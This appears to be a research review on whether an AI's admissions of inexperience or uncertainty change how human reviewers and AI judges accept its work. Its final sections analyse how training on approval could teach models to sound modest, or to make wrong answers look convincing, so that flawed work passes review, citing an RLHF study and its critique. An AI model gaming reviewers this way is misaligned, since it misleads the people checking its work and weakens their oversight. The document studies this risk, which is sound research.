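*Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* suggests that low expectations may not be enough to make people more forgiving of failures. In its main experiment, Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025) analyzed responses from 415 people who had watched two videos of a robot. In the first, the robot worked in a restaurant, either flawlessly or with a series of mistakes. In the second, the same robot failed in a museum, for example by talking over a visitor. Half the participants saw a version in which the robot apologized and gave a reason for each failure.

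When the robots gave no explanations, people with low expectations rated both of them about the same as people with high expectations did. When the robots did explain, people who expected little of Furhat, a talking head, were more satisfied with its explanations than people who expected more (3.56 against 3.25 out of 5) and rated it as more expressive. Expectations still made no significant difference for Pepper, a humanoid robot that dropped an object in the museum.

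The ratings covered the explanations and how well the robot seemed to perceive people and express itself, so they measure forgiveness only indirectly. People also expected little of the robot because they had watched it fail, not because of anything it said about itself. Still, the result counts against a simple version of contrast, under which people who had already seen the robot fail should have rated it higher in the museum with or without an explanation.

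Low expectations also led to better results in two other experiments. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) set people's expectations of a robot high or low before they interacted with it. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent. With only 24 participants, the study is weak evidence on its own, but its result agrees with the travel study.

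Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied an assistant that looks for meeting requests in email. They tested three ways of preparing people for its mistakes: showing its expected accuracy, giving examples of how it recognizes a request, and letting people adjust its decisions. These helped preserve people's satisfaction with the assistant. But "accept" in the title means being willing to use an imperfect product, whereas a reviewer accepts or rejects particular pieces of work. A person could be satisfied with the assistant and still check their inbox for requests it missed.

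### A polite chatbot and stricter users

To tell leniency from weaker checking, an experiment needs both right and wrong answers and a record of which ones people accept. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2024), the politeness experiment mentioned earlier, has both. Students took a quiz of 30 hard multiple-choice questions. A simulated chatbot offered some of them an answer to each question and was wrong on nine. It wrote in a neutral tone for 68 students and used polite phrases such as "With respect" for 52. Another 76 students had no chatbot.

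Pak and colleagues found that students with the polite chatbot chose fewer of its wrong answers, although one might expect people to go easier on a polite machine.

The published acceptance rates are 64% for right answers and 25% for wrong ones with the neutral chatbot, and 62% and 20% with the polite one. These rates make sense as shares of all 30 questions. If they were shares of the chatbot's right and wrong answers, students with the polite chatbot could have scored at most 67.4% on the quiz, but they scored 69%. The table converts the rates to shares of the right or wrong answers, and counts an answer as rejected if the student chose a different one.

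| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | about 17% | about 33% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 11% |
| d′ | about 0.40 | about 0.77 |
| c | about 1.17 | about 0.82 |

On these figures, students accepted most of the wrong answers in either case. Politeness seems to have made them better at telling right answers from wrong and more willing to reject answers. Pak and colleagues also report higher sensitivity and more caution, but they call the effects modest. Their sensitivity scores, 0.79 and 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, appear to be calculated from the unconverted rates. If so, the scores make both groups look better than they were and the difference between them look smaller.

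Something other than politeness may have helped. The researchers had a chatbot rewrite each neutral answer, which could change more than the tone. One question asked who designed Hearst Castle, a mansion in California. The architect was Julia Morgan, but the false answer credited an invented Italian immigrant. The polite version of that answer ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry", which reads almost like a hedge, and the neutral version had nothing similar. If many of the false answers became this odd when rewritten, the oddness may have made them easier to spot.

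Pak and colleagues suggest that the polite answers attracted more attention, because students who received them found the quiz more mentally demanding. They also mention that a polite chatbot may have been a novelty. The answers students accepted differed significantly between the two tones, but their ratings of the chatbot's quality and their trust in it did not.

This is the best evidence here on how an AI's manner affects the acceptance of errors, and it doesn't support leniency. But politeness differs from claimed inexperience, since a chatbot that says "With respect" isn't lowering expectations or asking for patience. The students also learned right after each question whether their response was correct, so they could tell when following the chatbot had led them to a wrong answer. And they had no reason to let errors pass, because their score depended on avoiding them.

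### Leniency toward people

Teachers and managers often soften their criticism of weak work, and psychologists have measured this in experiments. In *Feedback to Minorities* (1998), Kent Harber asked white undergraduates to comment on poorly written essays. They were less critical of writers they believed were Black than of writers they believed were white. The difference was mainly in comments on content, which are a matter of judgment, and much less in comments on mechanics such as grammar.

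Harber and colleagues later found a similar bias among white schoolteachers, in *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias in Public Schools* (2012). Teachers went easier on a weak essay when they believed its writer was Latino. They did the same for a Black writer only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators.

These graders may have softened their comments without thinking any better of the essay. Jampol and Zayas (2021) looked at this possibility in *Gendered White Lies*. People first graded weak essays privately, then gave feedback to the supposed writers. The graders' feedback to women was more favorable than their private grades. This counts as leniency here because they had already recorded a low opinion of the work.

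These experiments show that graders sometimes go easier on a writer because of who they think the writer is. None of them varied the writer's experience, so they don't show that graders go easier on beginners. Harber's suggested reasons include sympathy, a norm of kindness to the disadvantaged and a wish to look unprejudiced. The first two might well apply to a human beginner, but they apply less clearly to an AI, which most lawyers probably don't worry about hurting or discouraging.

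Leniency can also help a beginner improve. A senior lawyer who overlooks a trainee's small mistakes today may have a better and more confident colleague next year. An AI that describes itself as "still learning" invites the same patience, but a chatbot doesn't usually learn from one reviewer's leniency, so it may make the same mistakes next time.

People sometimes respond to machines socially, even if they know better. Lee and colleagues tested a robot's apology partly because of earlier research in which people treated computers as social actors. The apology raised ratings of the robot's competence from 2.99 to 3.27, about as much as the forewarning did. A lawyer might therefore feel some sympathy for a struggling AI. But the lawyer has a much weaker motive for a white lie than someone giving feedback to an essay's author, because the lawyer's comments on the list go to a file or a manager,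 and the AI has no feelings to hurt.

Harber's distinction between content and mechanics may carry over to AI work better than his explanations do. A renewal date is right or wrong, so a lawyer checking it has little room to be lenient. A summary of a contract's risks is more like an essay's content, because the lawyer has to judge whether it is clear and complete enough. If claimed inexperience does lead to lenient grading, the effect will probably be easier to find in work that requires this kind of judgment.

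People can also exploit low expectations deliberately. *Sandbagging as a Self-Presentational Strategy* (Gibson and Sachau, 2000) describes sandbagging as falsely claiming or pretending to lack ability to lower others' expectations. A pool player who says "I haven't played in years" before an important game may be doing this. In AI safety, the word usually means a model deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, whereas the pool player intends to play well and be judged against a low standard.

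Sandbagging makes sense only if the audience judges by contrast, comparing the performance with the low expectations the player has set. An audience that assimilates the performance to those expectations will see a poor player, however well the player does. People's use of the strategy suggests that they expect contrast, though they may be wrong or have other reasons, such as taking pressure off themselves. The strategy also depends on the audience lacking better evidence of the player's ability. A lawyer with a record of the AI's last thousand dates, for example, can judge it by that record instead of by its claimed inexperience.

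### From kinder ratings to missed errors

There is reasonably good evidence that people rate a machine more kindly when it claims to be inexperienced, at least when it performs well and the claim is extreme. Reviewers may also let more errors through, but this is an inference from those ratings. No published experiment appears to have varied an AI's claimed experience and counted the errors that reviewers found.

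Claimed inexperience should lead to more checking at first, which is one reason to doubt the inference. In the travel study, people who read a low-competence label expected the assistant to be less usable, and one of the four questions behind that rating was whether they would spend too much time correcting it. A lawyer with the same expectation would give a higher estimate of p, the chance that a date is wrong, and so would have more reason to open contracts.

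The effect could reverse later. If the first 20 dates are better than the lawyer expects from a beginner, the contrast may leave the lawyer with a higher opinion of the AI than if it had introduced itself as a professional. The lawyer might then check the other 80 dates less closely. Ratings in the travel study went from lower to higher in this way during a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes, but nobody has shown that checking changes in the same way. A claim of weakness may also increase trust by making the AI seem honest.

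More checking and more leniency could also occur together and cancel out. Suppose 20 of the 100 dates are wrong and the lawyer finds 80% of the errors among the dates checked. Without the beginner's introduction, the lawyer opens 50 contracts at random, then finds and corrects about eight errors, leaving about 12 in the calendar. With the introduction, the lawyer opens 75 contracts and finds about 12 errors, but lets four stand because they are small and the AI is new, which also leaves about 12 in the calendar. An experimenter who counted only the errors left in the calendar would conclude that the introduction had changed nothing.

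## Admitted weakness as a reason to trust

An AI's admission of weakness could encourage a lawyer to believe that a wrong date is right, whereas a lenient lawyer knows the date is wrong and lets it stand. Someone who volunteers a fault can seem honest and aware of their limits, which makes their other claims more credible. If the AI hedges the date for contract 37, the lawyer may think "it tells me when it isn't sure" and accept the other 99 dates without checking them.

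This lawyer's standard hasn't changed. If a colleague pointed out a wrong date, this lawyer would be surprised and correct it, whereas the lenient lawyer would already have known about it. But an experimenter may not be able to tell the two apart from the dates each rejects. Someone who expects fewer errors sensibly wants more evidence before rejecting a date, so the threshold c can rise while d′ stays the same, just as with leniency. The experimenter would have to ask both lawyers how many wrong dates they think are left.

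### When candor deserves credit

Trusting a candid source more can be reasonable. Suppose the lawyer knows of two kinds of AI system that each get 20 of 100 dates wrong. A candid system hedges 15 of its wrong dates and five of its right ones, so only five of its 80 unhedged dates (about 6%) are wrong. A bluffing system never hedges, so 20% of its unhedged dates are wrong. If the lawyer thinks the two kinds are equally likely, the chance that an unhedged date is wrong is about 14%, which falls to about 6% if the lawyer learns that the system is candid.

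Then the lawyer comes across a hedge, a single "probably". Only the candid system hedges, so the estimated chance of an error in each unhedged date drops to 6%. In the earlier example, a check was worth making only if that chance was above 10%, so the lawyer now has a good reason not to check 80 other dates.

Trusting unhedged answers is a mistake if the system hedges at random. A system that hedged 20 dates this way would still have about 16 errors among its 80 unhedged dates, and a lawyer who mistook it for a candid system and didn't check those dates would miss all of them. A lawyer who thought the system equally likely to be candid or random would put the chance of an error in each unhedged date at about 13% and keep checking. An admission is a reason to trust a system only if candid systems make it more often than careless ones do. A general warning is not a reason for trust, because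 it appears under the answers of both.

### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

Research on automated aids has found a similar effect. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students used an automated aid to help them decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when this wasn't warranted.

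Honesty probably had little to do with this, since the aid only gave its judgment about the soldier. A likelier reason is that an unexplained mistake could mean almost anything. If the lawyer finds a wrong date and can't see why, perhaps the AI can't read contracts at all. If the lawyer knows that later amendments confuse the AI, the same mistake casts doubt only on its reading of contracts with amendments. This may also be why the drink-fetching robot's forewarning raised people's trust in it despite the wrong drink.

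Whether the extra trust is good depends on the aid. Students who abandoned a reliable aid after a few errors lost useful help, so an explanation that brought them back was an improvement. But an explanation, like a targeted warning, can leave people too confident about the errors it doesn't cover.

### Experts who express doubt

In three experiments published in 2010, Karmarkar and Tormala found that experts were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain, while people without expertise were more persuasive when they sounded certain. They argued that a mismatch between a source's expertise and its certainty draws people's interest. If this applied to AI, a chatbot with a strong reputation could become more persuasive by hedging, but one that introduced itself as a beginner could not.

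*Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion* (Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second of the three experiments, which used a restaurant recommendation. It had 1,018 participants and did not reproduce the finding. Experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by 0.28 standard deviations (margin of error 0.03 to 0.52). With a difference of that size, someone who heard the certain expert would be more persuaded than someone who heard the uncertain one about 58% of the time. For non-experts, the difference was 0.10 in the same direction and was not significant.

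Løhre and colleagues conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of being right, whoever expresses it. That agrees with the experiments in which an AI expressed its confidence in words, where people judged an answer more likely to be accurate when the AI sounded surer. The other two original experiments might still replicate, but for now there is little reason to expect an expert-sounding chatbot to gain influence by expressing doubt.

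In marketing research that Kim and colleagues cite, the most persuasive hedges implied a high likelihood ("probably" rather than "possibly") or took a personal perspective ("I feel like" rather than "It feels like"). This compares hedges with each other, so it doesn't show that "probably 1 March" is more persuasive than "1 March".

### Messages that include the other side

A larger body of research compares one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also mention objections or drawbacks. A two-sided message can answer the objection or leave it unanswered. The table shows how two-sided messages compared with one-sided ones in a 1999 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher.

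| Topic | What the message does with the objection | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not advertising | Answers it | Higher | Higher |
| Not advertising | Leaves it standing | No significant difference | Lower |
| Advertising | Answers it (few studies) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Advertising | Leaves it standing | Higher | No significant difference |

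Most self-described limitations, such as "Some of these dates may be wrong," raise an objection without answering it. An AI that wrote "Amendments are easy to misread, so I went through each one twice" would be answering the objection. Outside advertising, only messages that both raised and answered an objection increased both credibility and persuasiveness. The lawyer should be more wary of the claim to have checked twice than of the plain admission, because it encourages more trust and may not be true.

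The last row is also relevant, because a company that admits its product's faults is in much the same position as an advertiser. Admitting a drawback makes a seller more credible, perhaps because people don't expect it, but it didn't make the advertisements more persuasive. AI disclaimers might likewise raise trust ratings without changing which answers people accept.

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalyzed 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. The average correlation between using a two-sided message and persuasion was −0.002, practically zero. But the effect varied widely across studies, and they estimate that 95% of similar studies would find a correlation between −0.277 and 0.273. At either end of that range, a person who saw the more effective version would be more persuaded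 than a person who saw the other about 65% of the time.

Knowing more about the message may not make its effect much easier to predict. O'Keefe and Hoeken studied 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face. They ran 93 analyses that each accounted for one further condition, such as a feature of the message or its audience. In 90 of them, the predicted range still included effects in both directions. So a developer can't assume that an admission will make people more trusting or more careful without testing that wording.

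### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Doctors and financial advisors often have to disclose that they stand to gain from their own advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment showing that this disclosure can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

The participants, 147 students, played either advisors or estimators. Advisors examined a jar of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read one advisor's suggestion, and earned more the closer their own estimate was. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was high. For some of this second group, the estimator could read how the advisor was paid in large bold type under the suggestion. The six jars were worth $18.16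 on average.

| What the advisor was paid for | Disclosed to the estimator | Average suggestion | Suggestion above the advisor's private estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | Yes | $16.48 | Within $1 of it |
| High estimates | No | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates | Yes | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisors more than doubled their exaggeration when they knew the estimator would read about their incentive. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisors may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect the estimator to apply, or may feel that misleading someone is fair once that person has been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both reasons in further experiments.

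The disclosure would have helped estimators only if it had led them to take more than an extra $4 off the advice, because $4 only offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues report that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the conflict of interest.

The researchers printed the disclosure and the advisors volunteered nothing, so that result doesn't show misplaced trust in an honest advisor. Cain suggests that a disclosure could raise trust if it came from the advisor. A doctor who mentions that a drug's manufacturer funds her research may seem unusually open, or so closely involved that she must know the drug well. In one study that Cain cites, managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings gained credibility, at least for a while.

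People may also discount too little because they can't ignore a number once they have seen it, whatever they think of its source. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions on topics such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others read that it was random or that its source "may have been trying" to influence them. Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations above those of students who saw low ones, and none of the disclosures made a significant difference.

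An AI's figures could influence a reviewer in the same way. If the AI estimates that a contract dispute will cost $2 million but adds that it is very unsure, a lawyer reviewing the work may still give an estimate closer to $2 million than if they hadn't seen the figure. An experimenter might then think the lawyer trusted the AI because it admitted uncertainty, when the admission had only failed to undo the effect of the number.

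The coin experiment also differs from most AI admissions because it disclosed a conflict of interest, so the estimator knew in which direction the advisor had a motive to mislead. An AI's admission is usually about ability, so the lawyer doesn't know whether the true date is earlier or later. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. The argument defends results from Cain's own research, but it is plausible. If it is correct, people should find admissions about ordinary mistakes even harder to act on.

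The students were also anonymous, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions before handing them out, so advisors had no reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisors did have reputations. Deck and Tracy also conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and add that it may be unnecessary where advisors compete for clients. AI companies have both reputations and competitors. A company might still put less work into reducing errors once it has a warning in place, but neither experiment tested that.

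### Ratings of AI that admits weakness

*The Transparency Trap* applies the honesty explanation to AI. It reports a "transparency paradox" in which some people trusted a system more because of its disclaimer, which they took as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits. The evidence is a handful of written comments. One of the 52 participants, for example, wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

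The ratings don't establish the paradox, because the study doesn't report whether people trusted the passages more with a disclaimer than without one. Participants gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI, which had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold, or in a banner at the top. Average trust was lowest for the AI passages, at 3.84 out of 5, though finance was almost the same at 3.85.

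Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.23 to 3.40 across its three positions, and position had no significant effect. People who saw no disclaimer gave its influence an average of 3.12, so the question was not measuring the disclaimer's influence as intended. The comments justify a proper experiment on the honesty explanation, but they can't show how common the reaction is or whether it leads anyone to accept a wrong answer.

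The search-engine experiment by Kim and colleagues is much better evidence, and it suggests that admitting uncertainty does not increase trust. Average belief in the system's trustworthiness was 3.90 out of 5 with plain answers and 3.86 with first-person hedges. Willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91. One participant found it "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it".

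The trust score could hide an effect because it averages six statements about qualities such as the system's ability and integrity. If hedges made the system seem more honest but less able, the two changes could cancel out. People's confidence in particular answers is a better test. If the honesty explanation is right, people should be more confident in unhedged answers when other answers are hedged. But confidence in unhedged answers was 3.88 in the first-person group, compared with 3.95 in the group that saw only plain answers. Confidence in hedged answers was lower, at 3.44. The comparison between groups is rough, but there is no sign that hedging some answers raised confidence in the rest.

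A few participants thought the system hedged to manage its image, for example "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful". Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could add hedges to make false claims more persuasive. That is possible, but hedges like the ones they tested would probably make such claims less persuasive.

### When an admission should raise trust

An admission can change the lawyer's estimates of how often the AI is wrong and how many of its errors it flags. Suppose the lawyer first thinks that 10% of the dates are wrong and that the AI flags none of them. After a hedge, the lawyer decides that the AI flags half of its errors. If the AI has a long record, the lawyer has no reason to change the 10% estimate, so the chance that an unhedged date is wrong falls to about 5%. If the AI is new, the hedge may be the lawyer's main evidence of the AI's ability.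 A lawyer who now thinks that 30% of the dates are wrong will put the chance that an unhedged date is wrong at about 18%.

The same admission can therefore lead people to check a reputable system less and an unknown one more. This fits the students who began by trusting their aid and kept trusting it once they knew why it failed, and the people who had only read about a "toddler" AI and didn't want to try it. But these studies differed in many other ways, and the failed replication suggests that a source's standing may matter less than one would expect.

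How often the AI admits doubt should matter too. An occasional hedge suggests that the hedged answer is weaker than the others. The hedges in the search-engine experiment were frequent and random, so participants had little reason to think that they marked the weaker answers. Users might trust a system more for its candor if it hedged one answer in 20 and was usually right to do so. They would also have better grounds for checking its work less.

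The effect of an admission also depends on which answer it is about. If the AI hedges on the date for contract 37, the lawyer will trust that date less but may trust the others more. If the AI says "I'm weak on tax questions" when the lawyer is only asking about renewal dates, it gives the lawyer no reason to doubt any of the dates, yet it could still seem candid. Admissions like this seem the most likely to raise trust without prompting any checks, but none of the experiments on AI systems described so far has tested one.

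## Whether models could learn to pass review by sounding modest

If a modest introduction gets more of an AI's work accepted, training on reviewers' decisions could teach the AI to sound modest whether or not its work is weak. This could happen by selection, with no intent on the model's part, because training reinforces wording that gets work accepted. A model could also sound modest by imitation, because the people who wrote its training text often did. Or it could work out that a modest tone will help it pass and use one deliberately.

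The lawyer would read the same "I'm still learning" in each case, so the sentence can't show where it came from. Other evidence could.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Modest wording spreads while the model trains on acceptance, but not in a copy that trains on correctness |
| Imitation | Modest wording is already common before any training on rewards, and appears whether or not anyone will review the work |
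| Deliberate use | Modest wording comes and goes with what the model believes about its reviewer, ideally with written reasoning that explains why |

Imitation and selection can also combine. Training can only reward wording that a model already sometimes produces, so the model may have to pick up modest wording through imitation before selection can make it more common.

### What a reward for acceptance favors

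In the running example, 20 of the 100 dates are wrong. The ordinary lawyer rejects 14 wrong dates and 8 right ones, and accepts the other 78. Suppose training rewards the AI for each accepted date. Whether the AI learns to use modest wording then depends on how the lawyer reacts to it.

| Lawyer's reaction to modest wording | Wrong dates rejected | Right dates rejected | Dates accepted | Training makes modesty |
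|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 8 | 78 | No more or less common |
| More lenient | 10 | about 3 | about 87 | More common |
| Checks less well | 10 | 8 | 82 | More common |
| Stricter | about 16 | about 15 | about 69 | Less common |
| Checks better | 18 | 8 | 74 | Less common |

The last row is the most worrying because training removes an admission of weakness that helps the lawyer catch four more errors without rejecting any more correct dates. That is about the best effect such an admission could have. Rewarding a model when reviewers accept its work discourages anything that helps them find mistakes, including accurate hedges.

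A simple version of the process shows how fast this could go. Suppose the developer trains each new version of the AI only on answers that reviewers accepted, and each version sounds modest as often as the answers it learned from. The ratio of modest to plain answers after n rounds is then

ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × (acceptance of modest answers ÷ acceptance of plain answers)ⁿ

If one answer in 100 is modest at first, and lawyers accept 87% of modest answers and 78% of plain ones, half the answers are modest after about 42 rounds of training. If modesty instead makes lawyers stricter, so that they accept only 69% of modest answers and still 78% of plain ones, an AI that starts with half its answers modest is down to one in 100 after about 38 rounds. Real training is messier, but whether modest answers become more common still depends on whether lawyers accept them more often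 than plain ones.

The lawyer's leniency in this example gets as many of the AI's dates accepted as cutting its errors from 20 to five would. An ordinary lawyer accepts 90% of right dates and 30% of wrong ones, so the AI could make only five errors if it were to get 87 dates accepted. Becoming more accurate doesn't remove the incentive to seek leniency. With five errors, the AI would get 87 dates past the ordinary lawyer and about 94 past the lenient one, because a lenient lawyer also rejects fewer right dates by mistake.

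The experiments described earlier suggest that people react differently to different statements of limitation. People gave the travel assistant labeled a "toddler" higher ratings after using it, so training on such ratings might favor models that claim inexperience. People agreed less with the AI search engine when it hedged in the first person, so training on agreement would probably remove those hedges. Companies usually add general warnings outside the model's own answer, where training can't change them.

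The same selection can happen without the model learning anything. A company might try several introductions on its users and keep the one with the best ratings.

### Training on human approval

The closest demonstration of selection is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model.

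Wen and colleagues trained two small models and had people judge the models' work before and after training. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

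For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
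|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three setups, although the models barely got better at the tasks. With the first reward, evaluators did worse than chance by the end. The evaluators don't seem to have tried less hard after training. They still used the full three minutes on questions, spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

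The researchers also trained models with a correct reward, given only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Those models became more accurate, and human acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This comparison used only 160 of the 250 questions, but it is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

No one reported that the trained models passed review by sounding modest, but Wen and colleagues did not count hedges or admissions of weakness. The models' arguments became more consistent and their evidence more convincing, though some of it was made up, and their programs became harder to read. The study shows that training on approval can change how work looks without improving it, but the changes it found mostly made wrong answers look more solid.

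There are also serious doubts about whether the training was typical. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). During training, the software had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The reward model never received the passages, so it couldn't check the model's answers against them. Under these conditions the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could improve little besides how plausible its answers sounded.

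Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. For the programs, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and they suggest that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

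*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes the original authors' reply. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate reviewers who don't have time to check a long document.

That defense has some force, since many reviewers are in that position. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the truncation, so readers could easily take its results as evidence about chatbots in general. The better reading is that training on approval favors appearances most strongly when the model can't improve the substance. An AI that sees only the first page of each contract will never find the amendments, so its wording is one of the few things it can improve. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the incentive, and they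 say that models trained on user feedback have already learned to mislead people in real products.

### Raters who dislike uncertainty

Human raters seem to push models away from modesty. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined human preference data used to train chatbots and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this bias teaches models to produce whatever looks like knowledge, but it relies on other people's findings and reports no new measurements.

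Models' behavior fits this account. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and others that models favor decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and so hedge little. The behavior of the five models that hedged only a quarter of their wrong answers is also consistent with this account, although other parts of training could have produced it.

However, raters who supply this kind of data usually compare two answers to the same question. A hedged answer may look weak next to a confident one. A reviewer who sees only the hedged answer has nothing to compare it with and may go easy on it. Raters could therefore penalize hedging in side-by-side comparisons even if reviewers are lenient toward it in ordinary review, and a model could learn opposite lessons from the two.

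The penalty may also depend on whether raters can check the answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people who could see the reference answer marked answers as correct or incorrect. Their marks were right for 87.3% of plain answers and 87.0% of hedged ones. This shows no sign of a large effect, but the test used only 100 questions, and raters could become stricter or more lenient without changing their overall accuracy.

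### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, to compare systems and to supply the reward in training, because human judgments are slow and expensive. How hedges affect AI judgments may therefore matter as much as how they affect human ones.

The same study gave five AI judges the task. The researchers took answers that GPT-4 had written to factual questions, 844 of them right and 156 wrong, and added hedges without changing the content. The judges also had the reference answers, so the hedges should have made no difference.

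| AI judge | Right answers accepted, plain | Right answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

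Four of the five judges became stricter when answers were hedged. GPT-4o leaned toward accepting plain answers but toward rejecting hedged ones, with its threshold c falling from about 0.27 to −0.29. Its d′ also fell, from about 2.37 to 1.84, so hedges made it worse at telling right answers from wrong.

Overall, GPT-4o accepted about 81% of the plain answers and 64% of the hedged ones. By the formula above, a model that started by hedging half its answers and trained on GPT-4o's verdicts would hedge only one in 100 after about 20 rounds. GPT-4o may have rejected some hedged answers because of how the hedges were worded. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as a refusal to answer.

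Hedges could also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone, they won 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that GPT-4o, the model that hedged, was much worse.

These judges are now old, and newer ones do better on a related test. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave three models 500 pairs of answers in which the right answer sounded unsure and the wrong one sounded certain. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. When each judge checked its own verdict for bias, the two lower scores rose to 96.2%.

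The test has no version with both answers phrased plainly, so some of the remaining mistakes may be unrelated to confidence. The questions also came from a well-known public set, and a judge that can already answer them can ignore the phrasing. The same judges did far worse when the wrong answer came with invented citations (78.8%, 51.0% and 71.2%). Hedging might still have a large effect when the judge can't answer the question itself.

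Letting the judge inspect the work doesn't necessarily solve this. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could check the results of a database migration. It confirmed that all 200 rows had moved, but after a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work beforehand, it still failed the run, and the score dropped from 0.99 to 0.70. The case shows that a judge can verify that work is right and still mark it down because of how someone described it, although the description here didn't come from the AI under review.

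AI judges also differ in what they reward. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 AI judges compared pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate qualities. Even when two judges preferred different responses, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which response had more of a given quality. Much of their disagreement seems to have come from weighting the qualities differently.

The preferences that developers train on vary in the same way. In one collection that Cao and colleagues studied, the preferred responses tended to be wordier, and in another they tended to be shorter. Acknowledging a limitation could easily help a response in one collection and hurt it in another. Developers can also change how much each quality counts. By learning new weights for the 87 qualities, the researchers raised the judges' average agreement with a chosen standard from 66.5% to 72.0%.

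Nearly all of this evidence is about hedges. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of human raters or AI judges who were shown the same work with and without a claim of inexperience.

### Modesty by imitation

People hedge for many reasons besides doubt, such as politeness. A model that learned to write from them would pick up their hedging phrases, so its hedges might be only loosely connected to how sure it is.

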